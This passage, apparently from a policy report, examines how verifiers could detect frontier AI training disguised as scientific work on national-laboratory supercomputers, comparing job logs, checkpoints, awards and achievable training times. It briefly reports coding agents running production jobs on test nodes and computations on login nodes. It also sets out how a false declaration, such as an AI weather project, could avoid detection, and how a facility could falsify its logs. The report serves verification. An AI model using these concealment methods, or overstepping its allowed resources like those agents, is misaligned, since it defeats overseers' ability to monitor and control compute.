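The biggest award on Aurora, 3 million node-hours, goes to AuroraGPT, which is openly an AI project, so it is no precedent for a disguised run either. Even the director's discretionary time would not be enough, because 30 per cent of Frontier for a year is about 25 million node-hours, a little over a third of the run.

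A dishonest user is therefore limited to a much smaller training run. Diverting an award of a million node-hours would supply one sixty-eighth of the computing for the trillion-parameter model. That could still matter under a rule with a low compute threshold, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

Even if the project obtained computing time, its records would differ from those of a climate simulation in several ways, some more revealing than others.

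With a limit of 24 hours per job, the run would need at least 300 consecutive jobs on the whole machine. A chain of jobs is weak evidence by itself, since a climate simulation covering several decades also runs this way, with each job starting where the previous one stopped. But it would be unusual for one project to fill the machine for ten months.

At one failure per 50,000 node-hours, the run would have about 1,360 node failures, or roughly one every five hours. If each failure ended the job, the log would show well over a thousand restarts. A climate simulation of the same size would have as many failures but might recover differently. Graziani and colleagues note that training can continue after losing a node, because it loses only a small part of one batch's gradient. An Earth-system model that loses a node loses the data for part of the simulated planet and must return to its last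 checkpoint. A supposed climate project that kept running through such failures would deserve a closer look.

A training run uses AI libraries such as PyTorch and does not need an atmosphere model, so the climate proposal would be hard to defend if the launch log never showed SCREAM or another climate code. The presence of PyTorch is much weaker evidence than it once was, because genuine climate jobs can also load AI software. For example, William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received a 2026 INCITE award and is using machine learning to generate very large sets of possible weather extremes.

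**Stored data.** Checkpoints would probably differ in size. Graziani and colleagues assume that an average job saves 200 gigabytes per node, which comes to 1.9 petabytes for the whole of Frontier and takes about five minutes to write. A trillion-parameter model needs around 14 bytes per parameter for its weights and the running averages that guide the updates, so its checkpoint would be about 14 terabytes and take a few seconds. The best interval between checkpoints also changes, by an approximation that the study adapts from earlier work:

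node-hours between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × node-hours per checkpoint ÷ failures per node-hour)

The simulation should save its state about once an hour and the training run about once every five minutes. But real programs often don't save at the best interval, and some climate models save far less than 200 gigabytes per node, so neither figure would be conclusive. The scientific output is a better clue, because a climate simulation regularly writes maps of temperature, wind and rain, usually in a standard format such as NetCDF, which Darshan can count. A training run reads tens of terabytes of text and produces a set of parameters.

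The clearest mismatch would be the absence of any climate science, since nearly a year of computing on Frontier should produce datasets that hundreds of researchers want to use. This mismatch would also be the slowest to appear, because papers often come out a year or more after the computing. By then the model would be finished, so rules could no longer prevent the run, though they might still be used to punish it.

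The size of the request and the missing climate code are the strongest of these signs, and an investigator would have both early. They are strong because the example is extreme. If the diverted award were a million node-hours, its size would be normal, and the investigator would have to rely on the code, the libraries and the files.

### How facilities have discovered misuse

People have misused scientific computers, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Like hidden training, mining uses a lot of computing and has nothing to do with the declared research.

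In 2014 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of computing at two American universities to mine bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The universities ended his access, and the government suspended him from federal funding.

A 2018 case at a nuclear weapons laboratory is closer to the subject. The Russian Federal Nuclear Centre in Sarov confirmed that employees had tried to use its computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to Russian press reports, the laboratory deliberately kept the supercomputer isolated from the internet, and security staff noticed when the employees connected it.

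In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputing centres across Europe. The operators of ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, shut out all users after finding that someone had exploited its login nodes, the computers through which users connect to it. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also closed access. The security team of EGI, a European federation of computing centres, found that attackers were using stolen credentials to move between sites and were mining cryptocurrency at some of them. An intruder using stolen credentials appears in the scheduler and the login system as the scientist they belong to.

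The public accounts are much clearer about who was affected than about how long the misuse lasted, so they are poor evidence of how quickly a facility would react. They are also a biased sample because they omit cases that no one noticed. In Sarov and Edinburgh, the discovery came from a forbidden connection and a breached login, not from comparing a project's jobs with its stated science. This weakens the analogy with training, because mining software has to keep contacting an outside network to earn anything, whereas a training run can continue for months without outside contact once its data are in place.

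A large run would still be much harder to overlook than these cases. The American researcher's mining used little of the machines' capacity, yet it was discovered. A project that occupied most of Frontier would also displace other users, who would complain.

### Accounts, intentions and AI agents

A job log identifies the account that submitted a job, but it doesn't show why the person using the account wanted the job run, or even whether a person made the decision. In 2020, the main reason for doubt was stolen credentials. Now many users also let AI agents, programs that write code and issue commands on their own, work through their accounts.

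*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of coding agents on Harvard's research cluster between July 7 and August 1, 2026. The cluster has more than 1,740 nodes and 2,000 GPUs, and 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs in that period. Users who ran coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor made up 19.5 per cent of those observed. Agents accounted for 55.8 per cent of job submissions and 42.7 per cent of GPU-hours.

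The researchers could not have gotten these figures from the scheduler's log alone, because agents and humans share the same accounts. They also recorded the programs running on the login nodes five times a second and traced each one back through the chain of programs that had started it. They counted the activity as an agent's if the chain led to a known agent and as human if it led to a person's command window with no agent in between, and they left out everything else.

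Agents also change what normal use looks like. In the Harvard data, users or their software cancelled 10.3 per cent of agent-submitted jobs, compared with 2.3 per cent of human-submitted ones. Almost a third of the agents' jobs ended within a minute, compared with 9.3 per cent of the humans' jobs. An investigator who treats repeated failures, odd changes of plan or bursts of activity at night as suspicious would now raise many false alarms.

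Agents also make it harder to establish who is responsible for a job. Zheng and colleagues saw agents run production work on nodes reserved for tests and run computations on login nodes. They also warn that third-party extensions to an agent run with the user's identity and access, and could waste computing time. A scientist asked about a strange job might truthfully say she hadn't known about it. And because agents change their plans as they go and keep few notes, a reviewer may be unable to tell which of many runs produced a published result.

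This evidence comes from one university cluster, which is far smaller than a leadership-class machine and has no committee reviewing each project for four months. Agents have a limited effect on a search for frontier training, because 68 million node-hours would not look like a normal award even if agents filled the log with short, confusing jobs. Those jobs matter more for smaller runs, where an investigator has to judge a project by the details of its jobs.

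### When the facility itself is hiding the run

All the evidence so far concerns users hiding their work from the facility. Each safeguard depends on someone at the facility who wants to know the truth, whether a reviewer who questions the request, an engineer who notices that the climate code never ran, or a manager who asks for the missing results. If the government ordered the facility to train the model, these people would carry out the plan or keep quiet about it.

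The Department of Energy could also set aside the allocation limits, since INCITE's 60 per cent share and its expected award of up to 2 million node-hours are the department's own policies. The facility could reserve the machine without holding a competition. It would still have accurate logs for its own use, since it could not run the machine without them, but a verifier would see only the logs it handed over, and those might be falsified.

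At an open facility, a verifier could still use the published awards to check for a secret run. If such a run took 68 million of Frontier's 82 million node-hours, only 14 million would remain for all other projects that year. The verifier could add up the public awards, compare the total with the remaining node-hours, and ask the named investigators whether they had received the time they were awarded. This check would not work for El Capitan, because its projects are secret.

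## The case that AI training at national laboratories needs no cover

According to this argument, a verifier who looks for disguised training runs is wasting effort, because a government has no reason to hide a run at its own laboratory while it can announce it. To hide one, it would have to swear the staff to secrecy, prepare false records for the verifier and explain why months of scientific work had not been done. States already train models openly at their laboratories, and a state that wants a bigger model than its laboratory can handle will use a commercial data centre, which has more of the right processors.

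### The Genesis Mission after one year

Much of the evidence comes from the United States. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department now often writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, so a verifier would need to search its documents for both terms.

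By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that there were 278 projects in July and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The mission's published challenges include designing weapons systems faster, so the government has announced even some of its military aims.

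Many of the projects mix simulation with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes twelve awards totaling $159 million. In one, a team led by the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. Another, led by MIT, will combine AI with supercomputer calculations in particle physics. A verifier reviewing the MIT project's jobs should expect to find both kinds of computing under the same project name.

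Companies supply a good part of the equipment. The department values its partners' contributions of AI tools and computing resources at $2.5 billion, up from the $800 million it announced in July. This includes $60 million pledged by Microsoft, of which, Burt reports, $40 million is cloud and AI credits spread over three years and the rest pays for engineering and support. Zhang (2025) noted that the department did not give the companies' share of the cost when it announced nine new laboratory supercomputers in October 2025.

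The Department of Energy is also open about wanting to train models. The news items in its *The Genesis Mission* (2025) include an August 2026 invitation to apply to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* describes two shared programmes. A consortium called ModCon develops AI models and tools for science, and researchers can train large models on the American Science Cloud.

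### Which of the machines exist

Oak Ridge's Lux is the only new Genesis machine that the department reports having brought into service. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) announced it as a machine for "large-scale AI training", and it entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026.

| Machine | Laboratory | Hardware | Announced use | Status in late 2026 |
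|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD GPUs | AI training, inference and simulation | In service |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Training models for open science | Late or nearly so; no announced opening |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, as first announced | Training models for open science | Planned, no firm date |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Classified weapons work | Full deployment expected in 2027–28 |
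| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Open science, including large general-purpose models | Full deployment expected in 2027–28 |

Equinox's status is the hardest to determine. In October 2025 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised that construction would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* specified the first half of 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". The department's anniversary statement on November 24 refers to the mission's "first" supercomputer, meaning Lux. Equinox may be partly installed, but nobody has announced that it is open to users.

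Less is certain about Solstice, although it would be ten times the size. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who was paying for the machine, where it would stand and what research it was for. Argonne has since said it will be on the laboratory's campus. At Los Alamos, NNSA expected the first server with the new NVIDIA processor to arrive for testing in the summer of 2026, so Mission and Vision were still far from running anything large.

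A company that wants to train a model at a national laboratory can buy time on Lux without posing as a scientific research group. According to OLCF, half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and AMD, which helped pay for Lux, shares the other half with paying customers. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, enough to run 400 nodes for eighteen days. But paying customers at the department's facilities generally don't have to publish their results. For up to half of Lux's node-hours, outsiders therefore lose the published results, which are the last and most public record an ordinary science project leaves.

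The announcements also describe programmes and machines, not training runs, and none gives the number of parameters, tokens or FLOP for a particular model. A verifier who read them all would know that Oak Ridge trains models on Lux, but not whether training the largest one took a day or four months.

### Language models trained openly on public machines

Some European projects have published those details. The most complete example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger version used 4,096 of the roughly 10,800 NVIDIA processors in Alps, the centre's main supercomputer, and took about six million GPU-hours, equivalent to two months of continuous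 use of those processors.

LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses the same AMD accelerator as Frontier. Luukkonen and colleagues trained a model for Finnish, English and computer code there (*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, 2024). The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained one copy of its OLMo model on LUMI, and *OLMo* (Groeneveld and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The FLOP figures below come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

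| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Processors | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Poro | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 512 AMD MI250X | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| OLMo, LUMI copy | LUMI | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Up to 1,024 AMD MI250X | 8.4 × 10^22 |

Training Apertus took well over half as much compute as the largest training runs of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues estimate at 10^25 FLOP. Its makers also released the final parameters, the training code, the data recipe and many intermediate checkpoints, all of which outsiders can examine without visiting the site. These releases are much stronger evidence than an announcement, but only about Apertus, since more than half of Alps was free for other work at the time.

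There is less public evidence from China. In *BaGuaLu* (2022), Ma and colleagues report training a model of 14.5 trillion parameters on more than 37 million cores of the newest Sunway. The paper measures speed and scaling and does not present a finished language model. The parameter count also overstates the computation involved, because the model used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The published work on Tianhe described earlier concerned inference, and the models trained on LineShine predict the forces between atoms. China has therefore shown openly that its scientific machines can run this kind of program, but this supports the argument less than Apertus does, because it does not show that Chinese centres routinely declare large language-model runs.

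### Larger machines elsewhere

A Chinese developer may not want the supercomputer anyway. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, needed neither a national laboratory nor a scientific pretext to train its V3 model. It used 2,048 of its own NVIDIA GPUs and published the details in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as many as Apertus.

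In the United States the commercial sites are far larger. Colossus, which xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 GPUs, about 25 times as many as Lux has now. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the November TOP500 had the fewest new systems in 33 years as AI data centres absorbed the supply of new hardware. A government that wanted the strongest possible model would probably contract with one of the commercial operators. A weapons laboratory might still prefer its own machine for a model trained on classified data, but it could say so, as Livermore did for El Capitan.

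All this makes a good case that AI training at national laboratories needs no cover at present. A laboratory director who can announce a new model publicly, and attract partners and money by doing so, gains nothing by calling it a climate simulation.

### What a limit would change

Laboratories are open about training because openness currently has few drawbacks for them and brings in funding. If a treaty forbade training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a laboratory planning a run five times that size could no longer announce it, and a verifier could not tell from its past announcements whether it had given up the plan. Commercial data centres would also become a less viable alternative, since the treaty would surely cover them and verifiers would probably watch them first. The laboratory might then be the more attractive site, because it could refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

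The view that nobody needs cover is much more plausible under a rule that only requires reporting than under a limit. A government that already publicises its models would lose little by filing a form. It would have a motive to hide a run only if the model's existence or size was secret, which is more likely at Livermore or Los Alamos than at Argonne.

Past openness would still help the verifier by making a later silence noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If the Swiss team published every large model until the month a limit took effect and then published nothing, an inspector would have reason to ask what its members were doing. The silence alone wouldn't prove a violation, because they might have obeyed the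 limit and moved to other work.

### Why AI for science is the closer cover

Under such a limit, climate simulation would no longer be the obvious false declaration for a secret training run. The treaty would presumably still permit AI for science, so a laboratory could claim to be training a weather-forecasting model, which resembles a language model much more closely than a climate simulation does.

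The two kinds of model differ mainly at the beginning and the end. A language model cuts text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many weather models cut a map of temperature, wind and pressure into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers. In both, the lists then pass through a stack of layers called a transformer, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and contains nearly all the arithmetic. At the end the language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the weather model gives a map of the atmosphere some hours later. Each then measures its error:

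language error = −log(probability given to the actual next token)

weather error = average of (predicted value − actual value)²

From there the steps of training are identical.

Researchers at Oak Ridge have run such a model on about two-thirds of Frontier, a leadership-class supercomputer. In *ORBIT*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer for weather and climate with up to 113 billion parameters on 49,152 of the machine's GPUs. They wrote it in PyTorch and did much of the arithmetic at 16 bits. Another Oak Ridge team has tested a language model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. Apart from their names, the two tests would look mostly alike in a job log.

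Models of materials are a looser match. Many of them take the positions of atoms and predict their total energy. The force on an atom is the rate at which that energy changes as the atom moves, so a program that trains on forces has to differentiate twice, once for the forces and again for the gradient used for training. Rounding errors matter more as a result, and many research groups stick to 32-bit or even 64-bit arithmetic.

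| | Climate simulation | Materials model | Weather model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Starting state of the atmosphere and oceans | Positions and types of atoms | Maps of past weather | Text |
| Main arithmetic | Equations of physics, cell by cell | Neural network over neighbouring atoms | Often a transformer | Transformer |
| Usual precision | 64 or 32 bits | 32 bits, sometimes 64 | 16 and 32 bits | 16 bits or fewer |
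| Usual software | Specialised climate code | PyTorch or similar | PyTorch or similar | PyTorch or similar |
| Product | Maps of simulated climate | Parameters | Parameters | Parameters |

Declaring a training run as an AI weather project, rather than a climate simulation, removes several of the signs that would expose a false declaration. An AI weather project need not run atmosphere code, and it is expected to use AI libraries, read a large dataset and produce a file of parameters. Even an unusually large award has a precedent, since the largest on Aurora for 2026 went to an AI project.

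### What would still differ

The size of a training run is the best remaining clue. GraphCast, a well-known weather model from Google DeepMind, has only 37 million parameters. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that training it took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI processors. At their full rated speed, those processors could have done at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, one three-hundredth of the Apertus total. A laboratory that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared a weather model would be claiming a run at least 2,000 times as large as GraphCast's.

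The available data also limit what is plausible. ERA5, the European weather centre's reconstruction of past weather, has hourly global maps since 1940, roughly 750,000 in all, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Cutting each map into squares of four points by four gives about 65,000 squares per map and 49 billion in total. If each square is a token, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train on the whole archive once. It would need about 300 passes to use as much computing as Apertus did. Small weather models do train on their data many times, but one with 70 billion parameters would risk memorising the past instead of learning to forecast.

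This test is weaker if the laboratory can make its own data. OLCF invites users with time on both Frontier and Lux to generate datasets by simulation on Frontier, write them to a shared file system of more than 600 petabytes, and use them for training on Lux. The verifier would then have to find out how much simulated weather the project had produced and whether the simulation had really run. The simulation's records are at least separate from the training job's.

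The verifier could also ask to see the model the laboratory says it trained. If it is a weather model, anyone can compare its forecast for next week with the actual weather. A laboratory that had spent the computing time on a language model would have no weather model of the declared size to show. This check works badly for classified science, where the laboratory might refuse to show the model or the data.

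Comparisons of this kind don't help when the declared project is itself a language model. To answer questions about chemistry, a model such as AuroraGPT must also learn ordinary English, usually from a large amount of general text. The same model may be able to both summarise papers on catalysts and write software. Its makers could truthfully declare it as a scientific model, and accurate job logs would match that declaration.

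That affects how a government should write the rule. If the limit counted FLOP regardless of purpose, a laboratory would gain nothing by calling an oversized model scientific, because an oversized weather model would break the limit too. However, some legitimate science would have to stop or get permission. If the rule exempted science, every laboratory would have a reason to describe its language model as scientific, and the verifier would have to argue over how much scientific text, such as chemistry, the training data must contain to qualify.

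## Whether these machines could carry a frontier training run

A false declaration is useful only if the machine can finish the hidden run while the model is still worth having. The size of the run comes from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Its length then depends on the machine:

days = FLOP ÷ (processors × peak speed × fraction achieved × 86,400)

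Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one processor, in FLOP per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The fraction achieved is hard to predict because processors spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and nobody knows how much until someone runs a real model on the machine.

A dense model with one trillion parameters, in which every token passes through every parameter, needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that used 37 billion parameters per token, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, would need 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, 27 times less. A verifier who knows only that a model has a trillion parameters therefore knows little about the size of the training run.

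### The Oak Ridge measurements

The best-known test on a leadership-class machine is now three years old. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast Frontier could train dense models of 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters.

The largest model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory, and each of Frontier's GPUs has 64 gigabytes, so the researchers had to divide the model among many GPUs. They split the matrices of each layer among the eight GPUs of a node, which have fast links to each other. They then divided the 128 layers among 64 such nodes, which processed text in sequence, like an assembly line. One copy of the model occupied 512 GPUs. To train faster, they added more copies, gave each its own text and averaged the gradients. The biggest test used six copies, or 3,072 GPUs.

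The three models reached 38, 36 and 32 per cent of peak speed, from smallest to largest. None was trained long enough to be usable. Dash and colleagues ran the trillion-parameter model for ten iterations to measure its speed, whereas a full run on 20 trillion tokens would take about a million iterations at that batch size. In the published version, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2024), they write that they trained the models for only "tens of iterations". Some press reports nonetheless said that Oak Ridge had trained a trillion-parameter model on a small part of Frontier. Lockwood corrected this at the time in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*.

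Dash and colleagues used 3,072 GPUs in 384 nodes, about 4 per cent of Frontier. Each of the machine's AMD modules contains two chips that programs treat as separate GPUs, and a footnote in their paper explains that they count the chips. A reader who took the 3,072 for full modules would put the share at 8 per cent.

Frontier has 75,264 half-modules, each with a peak of 191.5 teraflop/s at 16 bits. At 32 per cent of peak the whole machine would do 4.6 exaflop/s, so the trillion-parameter run would take:

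1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (75,264 × 1.915 × 10^14 × 0.32 × 86,400) ≈ 300 days

That is 68 million node-hours. The calculation assumes that all 9,408 nodes work on the run without a break and that no work is lost to crashes. Its weakest assumption is that the whole machine is as efficient as the 4 per cent of it that Oak Ridge tested.

### From a small part of Frontier to all of it

In *Democratizing AI* (2025), Singh, Singhania and colleagues tested a much larger part of Frontier. Their program, AxoNN, trained models of up to 320 billion parameters on up to 32,768 half-modules, or 44 per cent of the machine's nodes. Each test lasted ten iterations. On 32,768 half-modules, AxoNN reached 1.38 exaflop/s, a record that OLCF publicised, but this was only 22 per cent of peak, compared with 36 per cent on 8,192. Doubling the hardware from 16,384 half-modules to 32,768 raised the speed by only 35 per cent, because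 the processors spent more of their time exchanging data. At 22 per cent of peak, the trillion-parameter run would take all of Frontier about 440 days.

The measured speeds also include repeated work. To save memory, a program can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. Both teams did this. The effect shows in a forecast by Singh and colleagues that an 80-billion-parameter model would take 25.5 days to train on two trillion tokens using 8,192 half-modules. By the rule of six, that is 0.44 exaflop/s, although they had measured 0.57 for the same model on the same number of half-modules. If Oak Ridge's 32 per cent includes such repetition, as a count of hardware operations normally does, the 300 days become 400.

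Their forecast for a 640-billion-parameter model is worse, at 15 months on the same hardware, which implies about 12 per cent of peak performance.

Dash and colleagues foresaw a different obstacle, the batch size. Their six copies together processed 9,600 text sequences, about 20 million tokens, before each update. All of Frontier would hold 147 copies, and at the same rate per copy each batch would contain 480 million tokens. The largest batch they knew of in training an open model was 16 million. With very large batches the updates become fewer and training can go wrong, so the error rises instead of falling. Keeping the batch at 16 million tokens would leave each copy only about 54 sequences to process between updates, too few to keep 64 groups of layers busy:

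idle time ÷ working time ≈ (groups of layers − 1) ÷ sequences per copy

The ratio rises from 4 per cent with 1,600 sequences per copy to 117 per cent with 54, and the run would then take about twice as long.

Engineers can work around this by interleaving the layers so that groups wait less, or by raising the batch size gradually as training proceeds. Singh and colleagues list a Google speed test on more than 50,000 processors with a batch of 417 million tokens, but a speed test doesn't show that a model learns well from such batches. A verifier should still plan around 300 days because it is safer to assume a skilled operator, though that figure is optimistic as a forecast of what Frontier would achieve.

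### El Capitan, Aurora and LineShine

The other machines have no comparable measurements of a trillion-parameter run, but all four have results on HPL-MxP, a version of the Linpack test that does most of its arithmetic at low precision. TOP500 lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflop/s, Aurora at 11.6, Frontier at 11.4 and LineShine at 7.92.

Frontier's estimated training speed of 4.6 exaflop/s is 40 per cent of its benchmark score. The slower estimate below assumes the same ratio for the other machines, while the faster one assumes training at the full benchmark speed. Both still assume a dense model, an uninterrupted run and no repeated work.

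| Machine | Benchmark speed (exaflop/s) | Days for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of benchmark | Days at full benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 206 | 83 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 296 | 120 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 301 | 122 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 433 | 175 |

Frontier could not reach the faster figure. Its benchmark score is 79 per cent of the machine's peak, while Singh and colleagues got only 65 per cent of peak from a single half-module that only multiplied matrices. The faster figure is more accurate for El Capitan, because its newer chips have a much higher peak than the benchmark score suggests. AMD advertises about 980 teraflop/s at 16 bits for each of the machine's roughly 45,000 processors. At 32 per cent of that peak, the run would take 98 days. A verifier should therefore allow for a run of three to four months on El Capitan rather than seven.

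The published results on training language models on Aurora are encouraging but few. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on four trillion tokens each, using 3,072 of Aurora's 127,488 tiles (a tile is half of one Intel GPU). Both models used 1.3 billion parameters per token, so each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of the trillion-parameter example. The team also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 220 billion parameters on up to 12,288 tiles, about a tenth of the machine, where it ran around 90 per cent as efficiently as on 384.

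That test stopped well short of the sizes at which AxoNN slowed down on Frontier, so it doesn't show how all of Aurora would perform. It does suggest that hardware failures are manageable. Vooturi and colleagues start each job with a few spare nodes. If a node crashes, or keeps running but produces invalid numbers, the software replaces it with a spare and restarts from a saved state. The software always keeps two saved states, in case the machine fails while writing one.

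LineShine is the fastest of these machines at 64-bit precision but the slowest at training. At lower precision it runs at 3.6 times its ordinary Linpack speed, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain to its CPU-only design. The 175 days are a best case for LineShine, because training includes work that the benchmark leaves out, such as reading text and averaging gradients. At a more realistic speed, the run would take more than a year.

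JUPITER, the German machine, has about 23,500 NVIDIA processors of the type that Singh and colleagues also tested on Alps, where they reached 23 per cent of peak performance with 6,144 processors. If JUPITER achieved the same percentage with nearly four times as many, the training run would take about 255 days.

So each of the five could probably complete a run of 10^26 FLOP if its owner gave up most other work on it for between three months and well over a year.

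### How far the frontier has moved

A run of that size was among the largest in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists Grok-3, released that February, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier would need almost three and a half years for a run that large, and LineShine would need two years even at its benchmark speed. El Capitan might do it in about a year.

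The largest runs of late 2026 may be bigger still. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If the record had grown at that pace since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Frontier more than thirty years. But single runs may not have grown so steadily. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and that companies use a lot of their computing for experiments. Even if Grok 4's run is still the largest, only El Capitan has a realistic chance of matching it within about a year.

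If the compute used for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a model that takes three years to train will be far behind the frontier by the time it is ready.

Commercial operators can train much faster. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs and 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for its computing equipment. An H100 peaks at 989 teraflop/s at 16 bits, so all of Frontier is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. Colossus 2 has roughly a hundred times Frontier's capacity, and at 32 per cent of peak it could finish the trillion-parameter run in three days.

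This comparison is approximate. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents based on their speed at 8 bits, and the ratio at 16 bits may differ. A single run is also unlikely to use the whole site. Both corrections are far too small to close a gap of a hundred to one. Training partly at 8 bits would widen the gap, because Frontier's processors are no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

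In China the gap is smaller but still large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has a benchmark speed equal to the peak speed of about 8,000 H100s. If the Chinese government wanted to train a frontier model, Horinger would offer at least ten times as much capacity as LineShine. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site has even more capacity than Horinger.

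The gap between national-laboratory machines and the leading AI supercomputers is likely to grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months and that private industry had pulled ahead of governments and universities. A national laboratory typically keeps a large machine for five years or more, and the machine falls further behind the frontier during that time.

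The owners of the new laboratory machines have published no training speeds, but NVIDIA advertises about 2.25 petaflop/s at 16 bits for its B200, a common Blackwell GPU. If each of Solstice's 100,000 GPUs matched that and reached 32 per cent of peak, the trillion-parameter run would take 19 days. Equinox, with a tenth as many GPUs, would need 193 days. Lux has only about 4,000 GPUs, made by AMD, but at the same speed per GPU it would have more than 60 per cent of the training capacity of all of Frontier.

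Solstice is therefore the biggest concern for a verifier, if Argonne builds it as announced. Anyone making a false declaration there would probably misstate the kind or size of model being trained, rather than claim to be running a climate simulation.

### Why smaller runs could still matter

All these comparisons use the frontier as their benchmark. But a rule might set its limit below the frontier, or the operator might want something that needs much less computing than a new frontier model.

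Fine-tuning needs the least computation. It continues the training of a finished model on a modest amount of new text, to give it a particular skill or remove a restriction. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 128 of Frontier's half-modules (16 nodes). Fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 14,000 node-hours at 32 per cent of peak, which the whole machine provides in an hour and a half. Checks based on the size of a job or an award would not detect such a run.

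Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a model with eight billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text takes about 54,000 node-hours on Frontier. Generating that text with the large model on the same machine would take far more computing time. A model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would need 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than 900,000 node-hours even if inference were as efficient as training, which it seldom is. A laboratory could avoid most of that computation by obtaining the text elsewhere.

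In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now rely on it heavily to train models to reason and act as agents. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference and needs less communication across the machine than ordinary training, so the batch-size and network problems that would slow a huge run on Frontier are less of an obstacle. The computing used for reinforcement learning can range from very little to a large fraction of that used for the original training, so a limit that covered only the original run would leave out much of it.

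Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both need a capable model to start from, so they are a bigger concern when the operator already has one, whether published, bought or stolen, than when it would have to train its own.

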